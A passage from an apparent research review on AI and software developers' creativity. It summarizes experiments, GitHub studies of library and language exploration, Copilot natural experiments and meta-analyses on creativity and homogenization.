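Four of the five pairs whose designs had no creative elements had given the AI the requirements and asked it to generate some or all of the design. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this defined the problem too rigidly, so the AI returned a design that closely matched the requirements. They compare this with earlier experiments in which people's ideas were less original when a list of features seemed mandatory.

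*Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) describes two such experiments, with 42 postgraduate students in the United Kingdom and 34 in Finland, all of whom had at least a year's experience in software development. They received 25 possible features for a health and fitness app and had an hour to sketch a design on paper. Some read the features as a list of "ideas," with lines such as "The system might measure calorie intake." The others read them as "requirements," with "shall" in place of "might." In the Finnish experiment, the requirements were also sorted into five levels of priority. Two judges then scored each design from 1 to 5.

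| Experiment | Features presented as | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| United Kingdom | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Finland | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Finland | Prioritized requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

All four differences were statistically significant. This is strong evidence that wording matters, because the researchers assigned people to the lists at random and the lists described the same features. The more original designs were also less practical, so a team building a payroll system might reasonably prefer "shall."

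It's less clear why the wording had this effect. Mohanani and colleagues think people fixate on anything called a requirement and stop questioning it. To check this, they asked participants how important the list had been in guiding their designs. People with requirements rated it as more important, but these ratings explained hardly any of the loss of originality. Adjusting for them only changed the correlation between a more structured list and originality from −0.43 to −0.40. A single survey question is a crude measure of fixation, so the explanation could still be right.

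These findings may explain what happened with the bicycle app, but everyone in the bicycle study had read the same requirements document, so the difference between pairs would have to come from what they told the AI. It seems plausible that a model given a complete specification would add little to it, because models learn to follow instructions, but the experiments with students didn't test this.

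The pairs' results support the idea only weakly. We can work out from the two papers that nine of the 11 pairs who had the AI generate design material gave it at least the main requirements, sometimes in their own words. Those nine averaged 1.2 creative elements per pair, and five of them had at least one. The other two pairs had two and four. The pair with four asked only for help designing an app that finds a secure place to park a bike, and all four elements came from the AI's suggestions. Pairs who pasted in the requirements may also have already decided to stick to them. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly choosing whether the AI receives a specification, a list of tentative ideas, or only the app's goal.

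In the meantime, developers could give the AI only the goal and ask for ideas, then supply the requirements and ask which ideas still work. This would take a few minutes and keep the practical benefits of a specification.

Vague wording can also lead designers to new features. One pair wasn't sure whether "crowdsourced" reviews had to come from the app's own users, and ended up adding a service that collects reviews from elsewhere on the internet. If an AI tool had picked one meaning without telling them, they might never have discussed it. *Seamful AI for Creative Software Engineering* proposes that developer tools expose some of their "seams," the gaps and complications that a polished interface usually hides. Applying this idea to requirements, a tool could list the ambiguous phrases and the assumptions it made about them. The proposal is untested, and too many of these notices would be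 annoying. But an ambiguous requirement is a good reason to interrupt a designer, because the answer may change what they build.

### Inspiration from other fields

Another hope in the 2024 agenda was that AI would bring developers solutions from other fields. The pairs in the bicycle study did some of this themselves. Fourteen of the 18 used analogies, usually with familiar apps such as Google Maps, Yelp and Uber. These helped them settle practical questions, such as whether a photo should belong to a review or to a bike park. But only one creative element, a review reminder borrowed from the ride-hailing app Lyft, came directly from an analogy.

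Another pair asked the AI for a data model of a parking lot as an analogy for bicycles. The answer included the lot's capacity and the number of free spaces, which the pair transferred to bicycles. The researchers credited this element to the AI, though the pair had thought of the analogy.

Apps that do nearly the same thing may be too similar to inspire anything unusual. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans*, tested more distant sources. They asked 140 people and seven AI models to invent features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack or a car. In one condition, they had to identify an unmet need and propose a feature to meet it. In the other, they received a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus or an orchestra, and had to propose a feature based on one of its properties. Nearly 900 other people rated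 the ideas from 1 to 5.

A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original than people's with or without a random source, but on average the models didn't benefit from one. For both people and models, sources that had less in common with the product led to more original ideas. The two highest-rated models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, benefited only when the source was in the half that had the least in common with the product.

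People often copied how the source looked, while models more often copied how it worked. Given a pickle as inspiration for a car, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. This may help explain why people's most original ideas in this condition were much less useful than the models'. A desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness.

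It would make sense, then, for an AI tool to find a distant source and explain how it works, leaving the person to apply the principle. Liu and colleagues didn't test that combination, because their participants and models worked separately. The closest test is *BioSpark* (2025), which evaluated an engineering design tool of the same name. The tool uses GPT-4 to collect mechanisms from nature that might help with a design problem. When someone saves a mechanism, the tool writes two short "sparks" on how to apply it.

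Twelve people, half of them professional user-experience designers, came up with ideas for a wheelchair that climbs stairs and a bicycle rack for cars. They spent 20 minutes on one problem with BioSpark and 20 minutes on the other with ChatGPT and AskNature, a website about biological solutions. They averaged 10.3 ideas with BioSpark and 5.5 with the other two tools. Judges who didn't know which tool had produced an idea rated the BioSpark ideas higher for novelty (7.1 against 3.9) and value (7.0 against 3.8), but lower for feasibility (5.7 against 6.8).

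Those gains are large, and access to an AI model alone doesn't explain them, because participants had it in both conditions. The way BioSpark presented and applied the analogies seems to have mattered. But it also wrote proposals that participants could edit and use, so the scores partly measure GPT-4's ideas. One of the two main judges was also a researcher on the project. GPT-4 tended to repeat itself when writing several sparks about the same mechanism, until the researchers included its 20 most recent sparks in the prompt and told it to produce something different. A developer who simply asks a chatbot for five analogies may therefore get very similar ones.

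*Leveraging LLMs for Design Ideation* (2025) describes another tool that supplies analogies during brainstorming. Ideas developed with its help received higher ratings, but the researchers say they still need to analyze ideas produced with and without AI before they can judge how much the tool contributed.

None of these experiments involved software, and there seems to be no direct test of AI-supplied analogies in software design. The effect could be weaker there. A wheelchair that has to climb stairs shares a physical problem with many animals, but it's hard to see how studying a sea anemone would help someone design a way to store reviews. Analogies from logistics, libraries or telephone networks might be more useful. A loss of feasibility might also matter less in software, because ideas are often quicker to try than in physical design, so developers can discard the bad ones sooner.

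### Hackathons, start-ups and requirements work

Hackathon teams have a day or two to invent and build a prototype. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four participants from different teams at an AI-themed hackathon in central Europe in September 2025. The two students had used AI to come up with ideas and plan. Neither of the two software engineers described doing so, and one left design to people because "humans have a different artistic sense." All four used AI to learn about unfamiliar subjects, which could lead to new ideas, but nobody measured whether it did. Zhou and colleagues also cite a survey of 151 people at an educational hackathon, who reported that AI sped up their brainstorming, which may produce more ideas but not necessarily better ones.

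Hackathon records could provide better evidence. In *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025), Falk, Chen and colleagues narrowed 193,353 projects down to 10,363 with suitable code. They labeled 619 projects creative because these projects combined software packages in unusual ways, had won a prize, and included data files that could help others reuse the work. The researchers used AI models as extra judges but didn't study whether AI had helped the teams. Other researchers could use the same measure to compare projects by teams that did and didn't use AI, though prizes are a rough guide to usefulness and judges' tastes may have changed.

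There is little evidence so far that AI makes start-ups more creative. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2025 study of creativity in start-ups that found only limited use of AI for creative work, and another study in which software teams rarely used it for design. Both studies predate the current models, and they show what people chose to do, which isn't necessarily what would have helped them.

A user story is a software requirement written as a short description of what a user wants from a program and why. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026), a research review, describes one study in which several models wrote user stories with about the same coverage and style as people did. But the models' stories were less creative and less diverse, regardless of model size. The review also describes studies in which GPT-4 wrote specifications about as complete and consistent as those of entry-level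 engineers, and models made human-written requirements clearer and easier to read.

These studies mostly compare a model's work with a person's, so they don't show what happens when a developer edits the model's suggestions or adds to them. But they suggest that models are more reliable at stating requirements clearly than at inventing them. This fits the bicycle study, in which many of the AI's contributions were sensible items missing from the list.

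### How good are current models as a source of ideas?

Most of these studies used older models, so we should be careful about assuming that newer models have the same weaknesses. Newer evidence is mixed, and it comes from research work rather than software design.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. For a developer who wants original features, this preference could be as much of a problem as the unoriginal ideas, because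 it suggests that the model may be a poor judge of which proposal to keep.

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model could be very good at choosing what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts had the same coding agent and limits on time and computing power, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task.

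These results are compatible. In an experiment with a measurable goal, a model can propose something, check whether it worked and adjust. It can do well by choosing and combining familiar ideas skillfully. The results don't show that it can find a question nobody has thought to ask.

Software design involves both kinds of work. A current model could probably help a team compare several ways to make photos load faster, because the team can measure the result. But there is no quick test for whether students care more about theft than about distance. To find out, someone would have to talk to students, or at least have experience parking a bicycle on campus.

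A model that reuses ideas can still be a useful source of inspiration. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, raters found the models' ideas more original than most people's, even though the models may have drawn on their training data. A technique that is standard in one industry can be creative in Boden's personal sense for a developer in another, though it wouldn't necessarily make the product stand out.

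### Which design tasks gain

AI helps most clearly when developers need a reasonable first version or a check for omissions. In the bicycle study, it supplied usable database tables and suggested accessibility and data protection requirements that one pair had not listed. It also helped people develop ideas they already had, such as the usage statistics for the city. Participants thought it suited new projects and the early stages of design, though one expected to work out the small details more efficiently without it.

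Distant analogies look promising for generating unusual concepts, provided that someone has time to weed out the impractical ones. The evidence so far comes from physical products.

There is little evidence that AI helps developers decide which problem to solve, what to leave out, or how to interpret an unclear requirement. In the bicycle study, those decisions depended on the pairs' experience and their willingness to question the document they were given. Such decisions may be harder still in an existing product, where a new feature has to fit old code and current users' habits, but the study didn't test this because every pair started from scratch.

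## Do developers try new technologies and combinations after they adopt AI tools?

Records from GitHub suggest developers try more new technologies and combinations after they adopt AI tools, at least for a while. Developers who use more AI try slightly more new combinations of libraries. Those who adopt a coding agent start working in more programming languages, though most of that increase fades within a few months. Unlike the experiments so far, these records cover thousands of people doing their own work. But they are weaker evidence of creativity, because a developer can try something new without having an original idea, and people may adopt a tool when they were about to try something new anyway.

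### Why researchers count libraries and languages

Most libraries serve a particular purpose, such as drawing charts or handling databases, so a developer who starts using a new one is probably doing something new. A new combination of libraries may also connect two kinds of work, which can be creative in Boden's sense. Similarly, someone who starts writing Swift is often building their first iPhone app. Researchers can count new libraries, combinations and languages in public code without giving developers a creativity test.

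But suppose a web developer asks an AI model to plot last month's sales, and the model writes a program that reads the data with the pandas library and draws the chart with matplotlib. If the developer has never used the two together, this counts as a new combination for them, even though the pairing is very common in Python and they may not have noticed which libraries the model chose. The counts also miss original programs that use familiar tools.

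These counts therefore measure exploration, meaning how far developers move beyond what they have done before. Exploration can lead to creative work by giving developers more to combine, but it can also be a chore, for example when an employer switches to another language.

### New combinations of libraries

The largest study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), analyzed Python code that 160,097 developers shared on GitHub from 2019 to 2024. GitHub doesn't record whether a person or a model wrote each piece of code, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the difference.

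To train the classifier, the researchers needed examples of human and AI code. The human examples were mostly functions (self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable coding models existed. For the AI examples, one model described each human function in English, and a second model wrote a function from the description alone. Because the two sets of functions did similar jobs, the classifier had to learn how AI code differs from human code, not which tasks people give to AI. In tests on new examples, it scored 0.96 on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning it has a 96% chance of rating a random AI-written function as more likely to be AI than a random human-written one. Using the classifier, the researchers estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024.

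Daniotti and colleagues then compared each of 100,097 American developers with themselves in other quarters. In simplified form, their model is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta a_{it} + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $y_{it}$ is what developer $i$ produced in quarter $t$ and $a_{it}$ is the share of their code that AI wrote. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between people, such as talent or curiosity, and $\gamma_t$ for changes that affect everyone, such as a popular new library. The last term, $\varepsilon_{it}$, is whatever remains unexplained. The effect of AI is $\beta$.

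A rise in AI-written code from zero to 29% was associated with a 2.7% increase in new library combinations. A developer who would otherwise have tried 40 new combinations in a quarter would try about 41. The effect is small, although classifier errors probably make the estimate too low. The data end before coding agents became common.

The number of commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by 3.6%. New combinations didn't rise any faster than commits, so developers may have explored more only because they wrote more code. The estimates don't show that developers tried more new things in a typical piece of work.

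Daniotti and colleagues also checked whether the new combinations were "AI slop," with obscure libraries that a model had added for no good reason. The results hardly changed when they counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, or sorted libraries into 124 broad categories so that swapping one charting library for another wouldn't count. This makes it more likely that the combinations were useful. It also suggests that developers were mostly exploring areas that many others already knew, which may be creative in Boden's personal sense but isn't very original.

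### Why did only experienced developers gain?

The increases in commits and exploration came entirely from experienced developers. For them, having AI write 29% of their code was associated with 6.2% more commits. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though those who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers.

Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes more quickly. That seems plausible, and it would fit Ribeiro and colleagues' interviews, in which professionals described using AI to lay out options and then choosing among them. But any extra exploration might also be harder to detect among beginners, because they encounter unfamiliar libraries all the time, with or without AI.

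In the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, Wachs interprets the results as a sign that AI speeds up learning. The data can't confirm this, because a developer can use a library through AI without learning how it works.

Comparing people with themselves also can't rule out every other cause. A developer who moves to a project in a new field may need both new libraries and more help from AI. In the 2025 preprint of *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues acknowledged that their design was "not optimized for identifying causal effects." They did rule out the possibility that the classifier was just mistaking exploratory code for AI-written code. Any code it labeled as AI-written from before AI coding tools existed was a false alarm, and developers with more false alarms didn't explore more.

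The preprint also claimed that AI led to combinations nobody had used before, and that individual gains therefore didn't reduce collective innovation. That would have been important evidence against homogenization, but the published article doesn't include this claim. Its results support only the narrower conclusion that experienced developers tried more combinations that were new to them.

### More languages with a coding agent

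A coding agent might have a larger effect than earlier tools because it can do much of the work in a language the developer doesn't know. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, describe this with an economic model. A developer takes on a project in some language if its value, $\omega$, reaches a threshold that depends on how hard the work would be. A chatbot does little to lower the threshold for an unfamiliar language, because the developer still has to understand and adapt its suggestions. With an agent, the developer only has to explain what they want and check the result. If the threshold is $T_S$ without an agent and $T_D$ with one, the agent makes the difference when

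$$T_D \leq \omega < T_S.$$

For example, a Python programmer might think a small iPhone app is worth a weekend of work with an agent, but not the month they would need to learn Swift.

To test the model, Quispe and Xu studied 5,346 GitHub developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code lists Claude as a co-author on the commits it makes, so the researchers could date each developer's first visible use. They compared 2,813 developers who adopted it between April and September 2025 with 2,533 who adopted it over the next four months, using only the second group's data from before adoption. They left out developers with fewer than five Claude commits, so the results don't apply to those who quickly gave up on the agent.

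Quispe and Xu identified the languages from 57 million changed files. The table shows how many more languages developers used than we would expect from the comparison group.

| Outcome | Month of adoption | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages used that month | 2.53 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| Same, without commits labeled as Claude's | 1.66 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Languages used for the first time | 1.19 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
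| Languages ever used | 1.60 | 1.89 | 2.07 |

The increase of 2.5 languages a month is large relative to the average of 0.9 before adoption, partly because that average includes months without any public activity. In the earlier months when these developers used at least one language, they averaged 2.9. Part of the increase therefore came from quiet accounts becoming active, but developers who had been active in at least half of the earlier months still gained about 2.1 languages.

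The increase in the number of languages developers used each month faded toward zero in the second half of the first year, though the estimates become imprecise after about four months. On this measure, most of the gain didn't last even though the developers could still use the agent. That isn't necessarily a bad sign for creativity, since a developer who tries several languages and then settles on the best one for a project may have explored sensibly.

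Developers also made about 35 more commits in the month of adoption, compared with an earlier average of 11. The number of languages per commit rose only in that month. After that, developers used more languages because they were doing more work, and the same may be true of the library combinations.

### First uses fall while the total grows

The number of languages used for the first time has to fall eventually, because each language can be new to a developer only once. Suppose there are ten languages a developer might try with an agent, and each one they haven't used yet has a 20% chance of being used in any month. If we call the month of adoption month 0, the expected number of first uses in month $s$ is

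$$10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^s.$$

This gives 2 first uses in the month of adoption, then 1.6, then 1.3, while the total number of new languages they have tried grows from 2 to 3.6 to 4.9.

In the real data, first uses fell much faster, with the increase dropping by almost 90% after one month. Running out of new languages could explain this drop on its own only if developers had tried about nine in ten of their candidate languages immediately. It seems more likely that many of them adopted the agent for a particular project, started using all of that project's languages at once, and then kept working on the project.

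The growing total of languages ever used doesn't show that the change lasted, either, because it still counts Rust for someone who edits one Rust file and never touches the language again. Early adopters were also adding languages faster than the comparison group before they adopted Claude Code, so Quispe and Xu don't treat this result as a reliable estimate of the agent's effect.

### Which came first, the agent or the project?

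A developer who has decided to build an app in Rust may install Claude Code because they don't know the language. Their first Claude commit would then coincide with their first use of Rust, even though they chose Rust first. Quispe and Xu consider this the main problem with their study. Activity rose in the month before developers' first recorded use of the agent, which is consistent with them starting new projects but could also mean they were already using the agent privately.

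The researchers repeated the analysis with each developer's adoption date set a year too early, and found no jump. This shows that their method doesn't produce a jump at just any date, but it can't show why developers adopted the agent when they did.

Another result fits the economic model better. Among developers who had been similarly active, those who had worked in few languages started using two to three times as many new languages as those who had worked in many. Quispe and Xu argue that a general burst of activity wouldn't produce this pattern. However, starting new projects might, with or without an agent, because a randomly chosen language is more likely to be unfamiliar to someone who knows fewer languages.

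The two explanations also overlap. A developer might start the Rust project before installing the agent, but only because they know that agents exist. In that case, the agent did expand what they were willing to try. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need some developers to get access for reasons unrelated to their plans, such as a free version reaching their region earlier.

### What developers can ship and what they can do alone

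Quispe and Xu distinguish a "production frontier," the languages in which a developer can deliver working code, from a "skill frontier," the languages they can use without help. They claim only that the production frontier expanded. A Python programmer who ships a Rust program by directing an AI agent hasn't necessarily learned to write Rust.

The researchers removed every commit that named Claude as co-author to check whether the increase in languages came only from the agent's output. In the month of adoption, two-thirds of the increase remained. This suggests that the developers were also working in those languages themselves, perhaps by fixing or extending code the agent had written.

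This does not show how developers perform without AI. They can remove the label, and chatbots and autocompletion often leave no trace in a commit. A person can also correct one line of a Rust file without being able to write the rest. The share of the increase that remained after removing Claude's commits fell from 66% in the first month to 56% in the second and 41% in the third. If developers were quickly learning to work in the new languages alone, we might expect that share to rise.

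### Early Copilot and incremental work

An older natural experiment largely avoids the problem that developers choose when to adopt AI tools. When GitHub launched Copilot in October 2021, it supported Python but, for business reasons, not R, another language popular for data analysis. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) compares 1,187 Python packages with the same number of R packages that had similar histories. The comparison stops at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT gave R programmers an AI assistant too.

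Copilot's availability increased commits by 28% to 40%, depending on the method. The researchers classified commits as substantive if they added a function and incremental otherwise. As a check, they had GPT-4o classify commits using the developers' descriptions. The table shows percentage increases from the versions of their analysis that measure proportional change.

| How they sorted commits | Substantive work | Incremental work |
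|---|---|---|
| Whether the commit added a function | 20% | 49% |
| The developer's description | 21% | 30% |

Both kinds of work increased, but incremental work increased more. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared Rust, which Copilot supported, with Haskell, which it didn't. Yeverechyahu and colleagues think incremental work increased more because existing code gives a model a well-defined problem to solve, whereas someone adding a feature must first decide what is worth building. The gap was wider in busier projects, which have more code and discussion for a model to draw on, and this is consistent with their explanation.

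The categories are only a rough guide to creativity. A new function may be routine, and fixing an obscure bug can take more ingenuity than adding a button.

A better model arrived in June 2022, and incremental work again grew more. Yeverechyahu and colleagues suggest that the gap may keep widening as models improve, but one upgrade to an autocompletion tool is weak evidence for that. Current agents can build a feature from a short description, so adding one now takes much less effort, though someone still has to think of it. The experiment is better evidence of how early autocompletion changed open-source work than of what agents do now.

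### Does the saved time go to creative work?

In their 2024 agenda, Jackson and colleagues hoped that developers would spend the time AI saves on creative work. The best evidence on how people reallocated their time comes from another natural experiment with Copilot.

When GitHub opened Copilot to the public in June 2022, it gave free access to leading open-source developers, chosen by a cutoff in an internal ranking. Developers just above and just below the cutoff should have been very similar, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the free access. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used this cutoff to study 187,489 developers over two years. Those with free access devoted more of their activity to coding and less to project management. A research review, *AI and jobs* (2025), puts the increase at 5.4 percentage points and the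 decrease at 10. Hoffmann told GitHub, in *Inside the research*, that the results were strongest in the first year.

The evidence partly supports the hope in the agenda. Open-source developers often see coding as a creative outlet, and many would gladly give up administrative work. Developers with free access to AI tools worked more independently and explored more. According to the review, they became involved in 15 additional code repositories.

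But more coding isn't necessarily more creative work. Project management includes discussing problems with users and other developers, and people in the bicycle-parking study found new features by discussing and questioning the problem. Working alone may speed up coding but give developers fewer chances to hear ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

*AI and jobs* describes a paradox in the Copilot studies, where individuals explored more but projects received mostly incremental improvements. This may be because someone who visits an unfamiliar project is more likely to fix a small bug than to redesign it, so developers could do work that was new to them while making only routine changes to the project.

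Newer evidence suggests that developers often spend the time AI saves them on supervising it. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Participants felt they were spending less time on most development tasks, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Their focus shifted from creating code to checking it, and the researchers propose that much of the saved time went into directing, evaluating and correcting AI. They reported being more productive but said it was becoming harder to concentrate without interruption. These are participants' impressions, and most of the survey period came before coding agents became widespread.

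Coding agents may not save much time. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), participants with an agent could often complete tasks they couldn't have done before, and with less effort, but they didn't necessarily finish sooner. This would still help developers explore new technologies, but it wouldn't give them more free time to do so.

Even if AI greatly reduced the time developers spend writing code, it would free only part of their week. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study of 21 developers, found that they spent 29% of their working time writing code. If AI halved that time without creating extra work, a developer working 40 hours a week would gain almost six hours. Participants used AI mainly for time-consuming coding tasks and less for brainstorming.

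The most recent survey is more encouraging. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 what they could now do because of AI that they couldn't do before. They analyzed 331 answers:

- 45% described familiar work that they could now do faster.
- 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach or not worth the effort.
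- 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents or building systems for them.
- The remaining 5.7% didn't name a specific task.

One developer described moving quickly from an idea to a tested prototype, "so I spend my time on architecture and judgment instead of code." This is the result hoped for in the agenda. But when asked about new abilities, the largest group of developers described working faster. Fewer than one in ten invited developers responded, and those enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to. Choudhuri and colleagues also didn't assess whether the newly possible work was original. Clearing a backlog of small repairs, for example, is valuable but may not require a new idea.

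## What do larger experiments outside software show?

The three experiments that compared coding with and without AI each had at most 20 participants, so each could easily have missed a modest effect on creativity. Outside software, researchers have tested hundreds of writers, office workers and product designers. On average, people produce somewhat more creative work with AI, and their work becomes more alike. These results all measure work done with AI's help. They vary widely, and only some seem likely to apply to programming.

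### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly divided the writers into three groups. One had no AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some of the writers had access to AI.

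Access to five AI ideas raised the average novelty rating by 8.1% and the usefulness rating by 9.0%, compared with 5.4% and 3.7% for a single idea. Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its audience and whether a publisher might turn it into a book, so it has little in common with the usefulness of a program. The writers themselves rated their stories about the same with or without AI. If people don't notice a change in their own work, we may not learn much from surveys that ask developers whether AI has made them more creative.

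The least creative writers gained most. Before writing, everyone took a quick test of divergent thinking by listing ten words that were as different from one another as possible. Access to five AI ideas made low scorers' stories 10.7% more novel and 11.5% more useful, enough to catch up with the high scorers. AI made little difference to the high scorers, whose stories already got good ratings.

Doshi and Hauser also used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

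Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Epitome*, found the same pattern with stories in Chinese, though they had only 31 writers across three groups. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, a later overview by Doshi, Hauser and co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes similar results for humorous captions and collaborative storytelling.

### What the combined results show

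A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. To make different rating scales comparable, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation $s$, which measures how much individual scores vary:

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{with AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{alone}}}{s}.$$

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. Many of these studies compared people to an AI model working alone, and on average there was no significant difference. Twelve studies compared people who used AI to people who didn't, and four measured the diversity of their ideas.

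Two other meta-analyses are larger. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* covers 44 studies of creativity and reports possible publication bias, in which studies with positive results are more likely to be published. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of homogenization. Their average effect size comes from a conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026).

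| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Effects combined | Average effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzner and colleagues | Creativity | 21 | 0.27 higher |
| *Uneven Gains* | Creativity | 141 | 0.54 higher |
| Holzner and colleagues | Diversity | 6 | 0.86 lower |
| de Rooij and Biskjaer | Similarity | 61 | 0.33 higher |

The 2026 estimate of homogenization deserves more weight than the 2025 one because it combines ten times as many effects. It suggests that AI makes people's work more alike, but usually not by much.

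These averages are a poor guide to any particular task. Holzner and colleagues estimate that the true effects on creativity have a variance of 0.326 between studies, or a standard deviation of about 0.57. If the effects are normally distributed with a mean of 0.27, about 95% of them lie between −0.85 and 1.39, and nearly a third are below zero, meaning that AI would make people less creative in those settings.

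It's unclear whether differences between participants explain the variation. Holzner and colleagues found a gain of 0.65 for laypeople and almost none for academic and business participants, and they conclude that experts don't benefit. But six of the seven effects for laypeople in their list of studies came from a single article, which used GPT-3.5 and mostly asked people for product ideas and similar suggestions. GPT-3.5 and product ideas also had above-average effects, so the model or the task could explain the larger gain instead. The academic group included students, who aren't necessarily experts. *Uneven Gains* also reports a larger benefit for non-experts, which makes the pattern more believable, but the two meta-analyses may share many of the same studies.

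The average effect also helps show how limited the experiments on coding are. Suppose an experiment gives AI to half of its participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27, it needs

$$N \approx \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.27^2} \approx 430$$

people. Saghi and colleagues tested each programmer with and without AI, which reduces the number needed, but probably not to 20.

### A week with ChatGPT at a consulting firm

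Most of these experiments used a single short task, but *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on people doing their normal jobs. In August 2023, the researchers randomly gave ChatGPT accounts to half of 250 employees at a technology consulting firm in China. The employees worked in technology, sales and consulting, or administration. Those with accounts used them an average of 34 times over about a week.

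Supervisors, who didn't know about the experiment, then rated each employee's creativity that week from 1 to 5. Employees with ChatGPT averaged 4.14 and the others 3.05, a difference of 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large for one week. Two outside raters scored employees' written suggestions for protecting privacy at work and found much smaller differences of 0.35 for novelty and 0.33 for usefulness.

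The outside ratings probably measure the effect on creativity better than the supervisors' ratings do, because a supervisor may give higher marks to someone who answers questions faster or hands in more polished documents, even if the ideas are no better. The written suggestions also have a weakness, since employees with accounts may have asked ChatGPT for help with them.

Sun and colleagues expected ChatGPT to help by giving people useful information and more freedom to switch tasks or take a break. They also expected this to depend on "metacognitive strategies," which means planning how to do a task, checking whether the approach is working and changing it if it isn't. Employees who said they often did this gained a lot more information and flexibility from ChatGPT, and these gains were associated with higher creativity. Employees who did it less often had no significant gain in information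 or flexibility.

The second group may still have become more creative. After adjusting for other differences between employees, the researchers found a 0.84-point gain in supervisors' ratings, and information and flexibility accounted for only 0.14 points of it. Their main analysis doesn't show that the rest of the gain depended on planning. The gain in novelty was smaller, and information and flexibility accounted for about half of it. This experiment gives only partial support to the idea that good planners benefit more, though the idea is plausible.

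This experiment is still the closest of these to software work, because the employees had several tasks and a real employer, and chose when to use AI. A new experiment could test the idea directly by training some developers to plan and check their use of AI.

### Should people think before they see AI ideas?

If AI ideas cause fixation, thinking alone before asking for them should help. *Timing Matters* (2025) describes an experiment in which 60 people came up with ideas for a piece of writing. Half used AI from the start and half came up with their own ideas first. The ideas of those who started with AI were 0.75 standard deviations more similar to the AI's. They also wrote down fewer supporting ideas, an average of 3.9 compared with 5.6 in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. The diversity of participants' ideas didn't differ significantly between the groups.

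*Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* reports less encouraging results from a trial in which 112 students wrote stories in two stages. Students who took turns with the AI wrote less creative stories than those who worked alone, whether the AI came first or second. Students who worked alongside the AI throughout did no better than those who worked alone. The estimates are imprecise because each of the four groups had only about 28 students, but thinking before using AI clearly doesn't always prevent a loss of creativity.

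The stage at which AI is used may matter more than the order. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment on writing metaphors. The metaphors became significantly more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but diversity did not fall significantly when people supplied the ideas and AI helped later.

A team that wants a good product may instead struggle to find enough options before it commits to one. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 148 three-person teams. The teams had 15 minutes to search for product ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 to review them. Some teams had AI only during the search and others only during selection. Teams in both groups sent it about 14 or 15 requests each.

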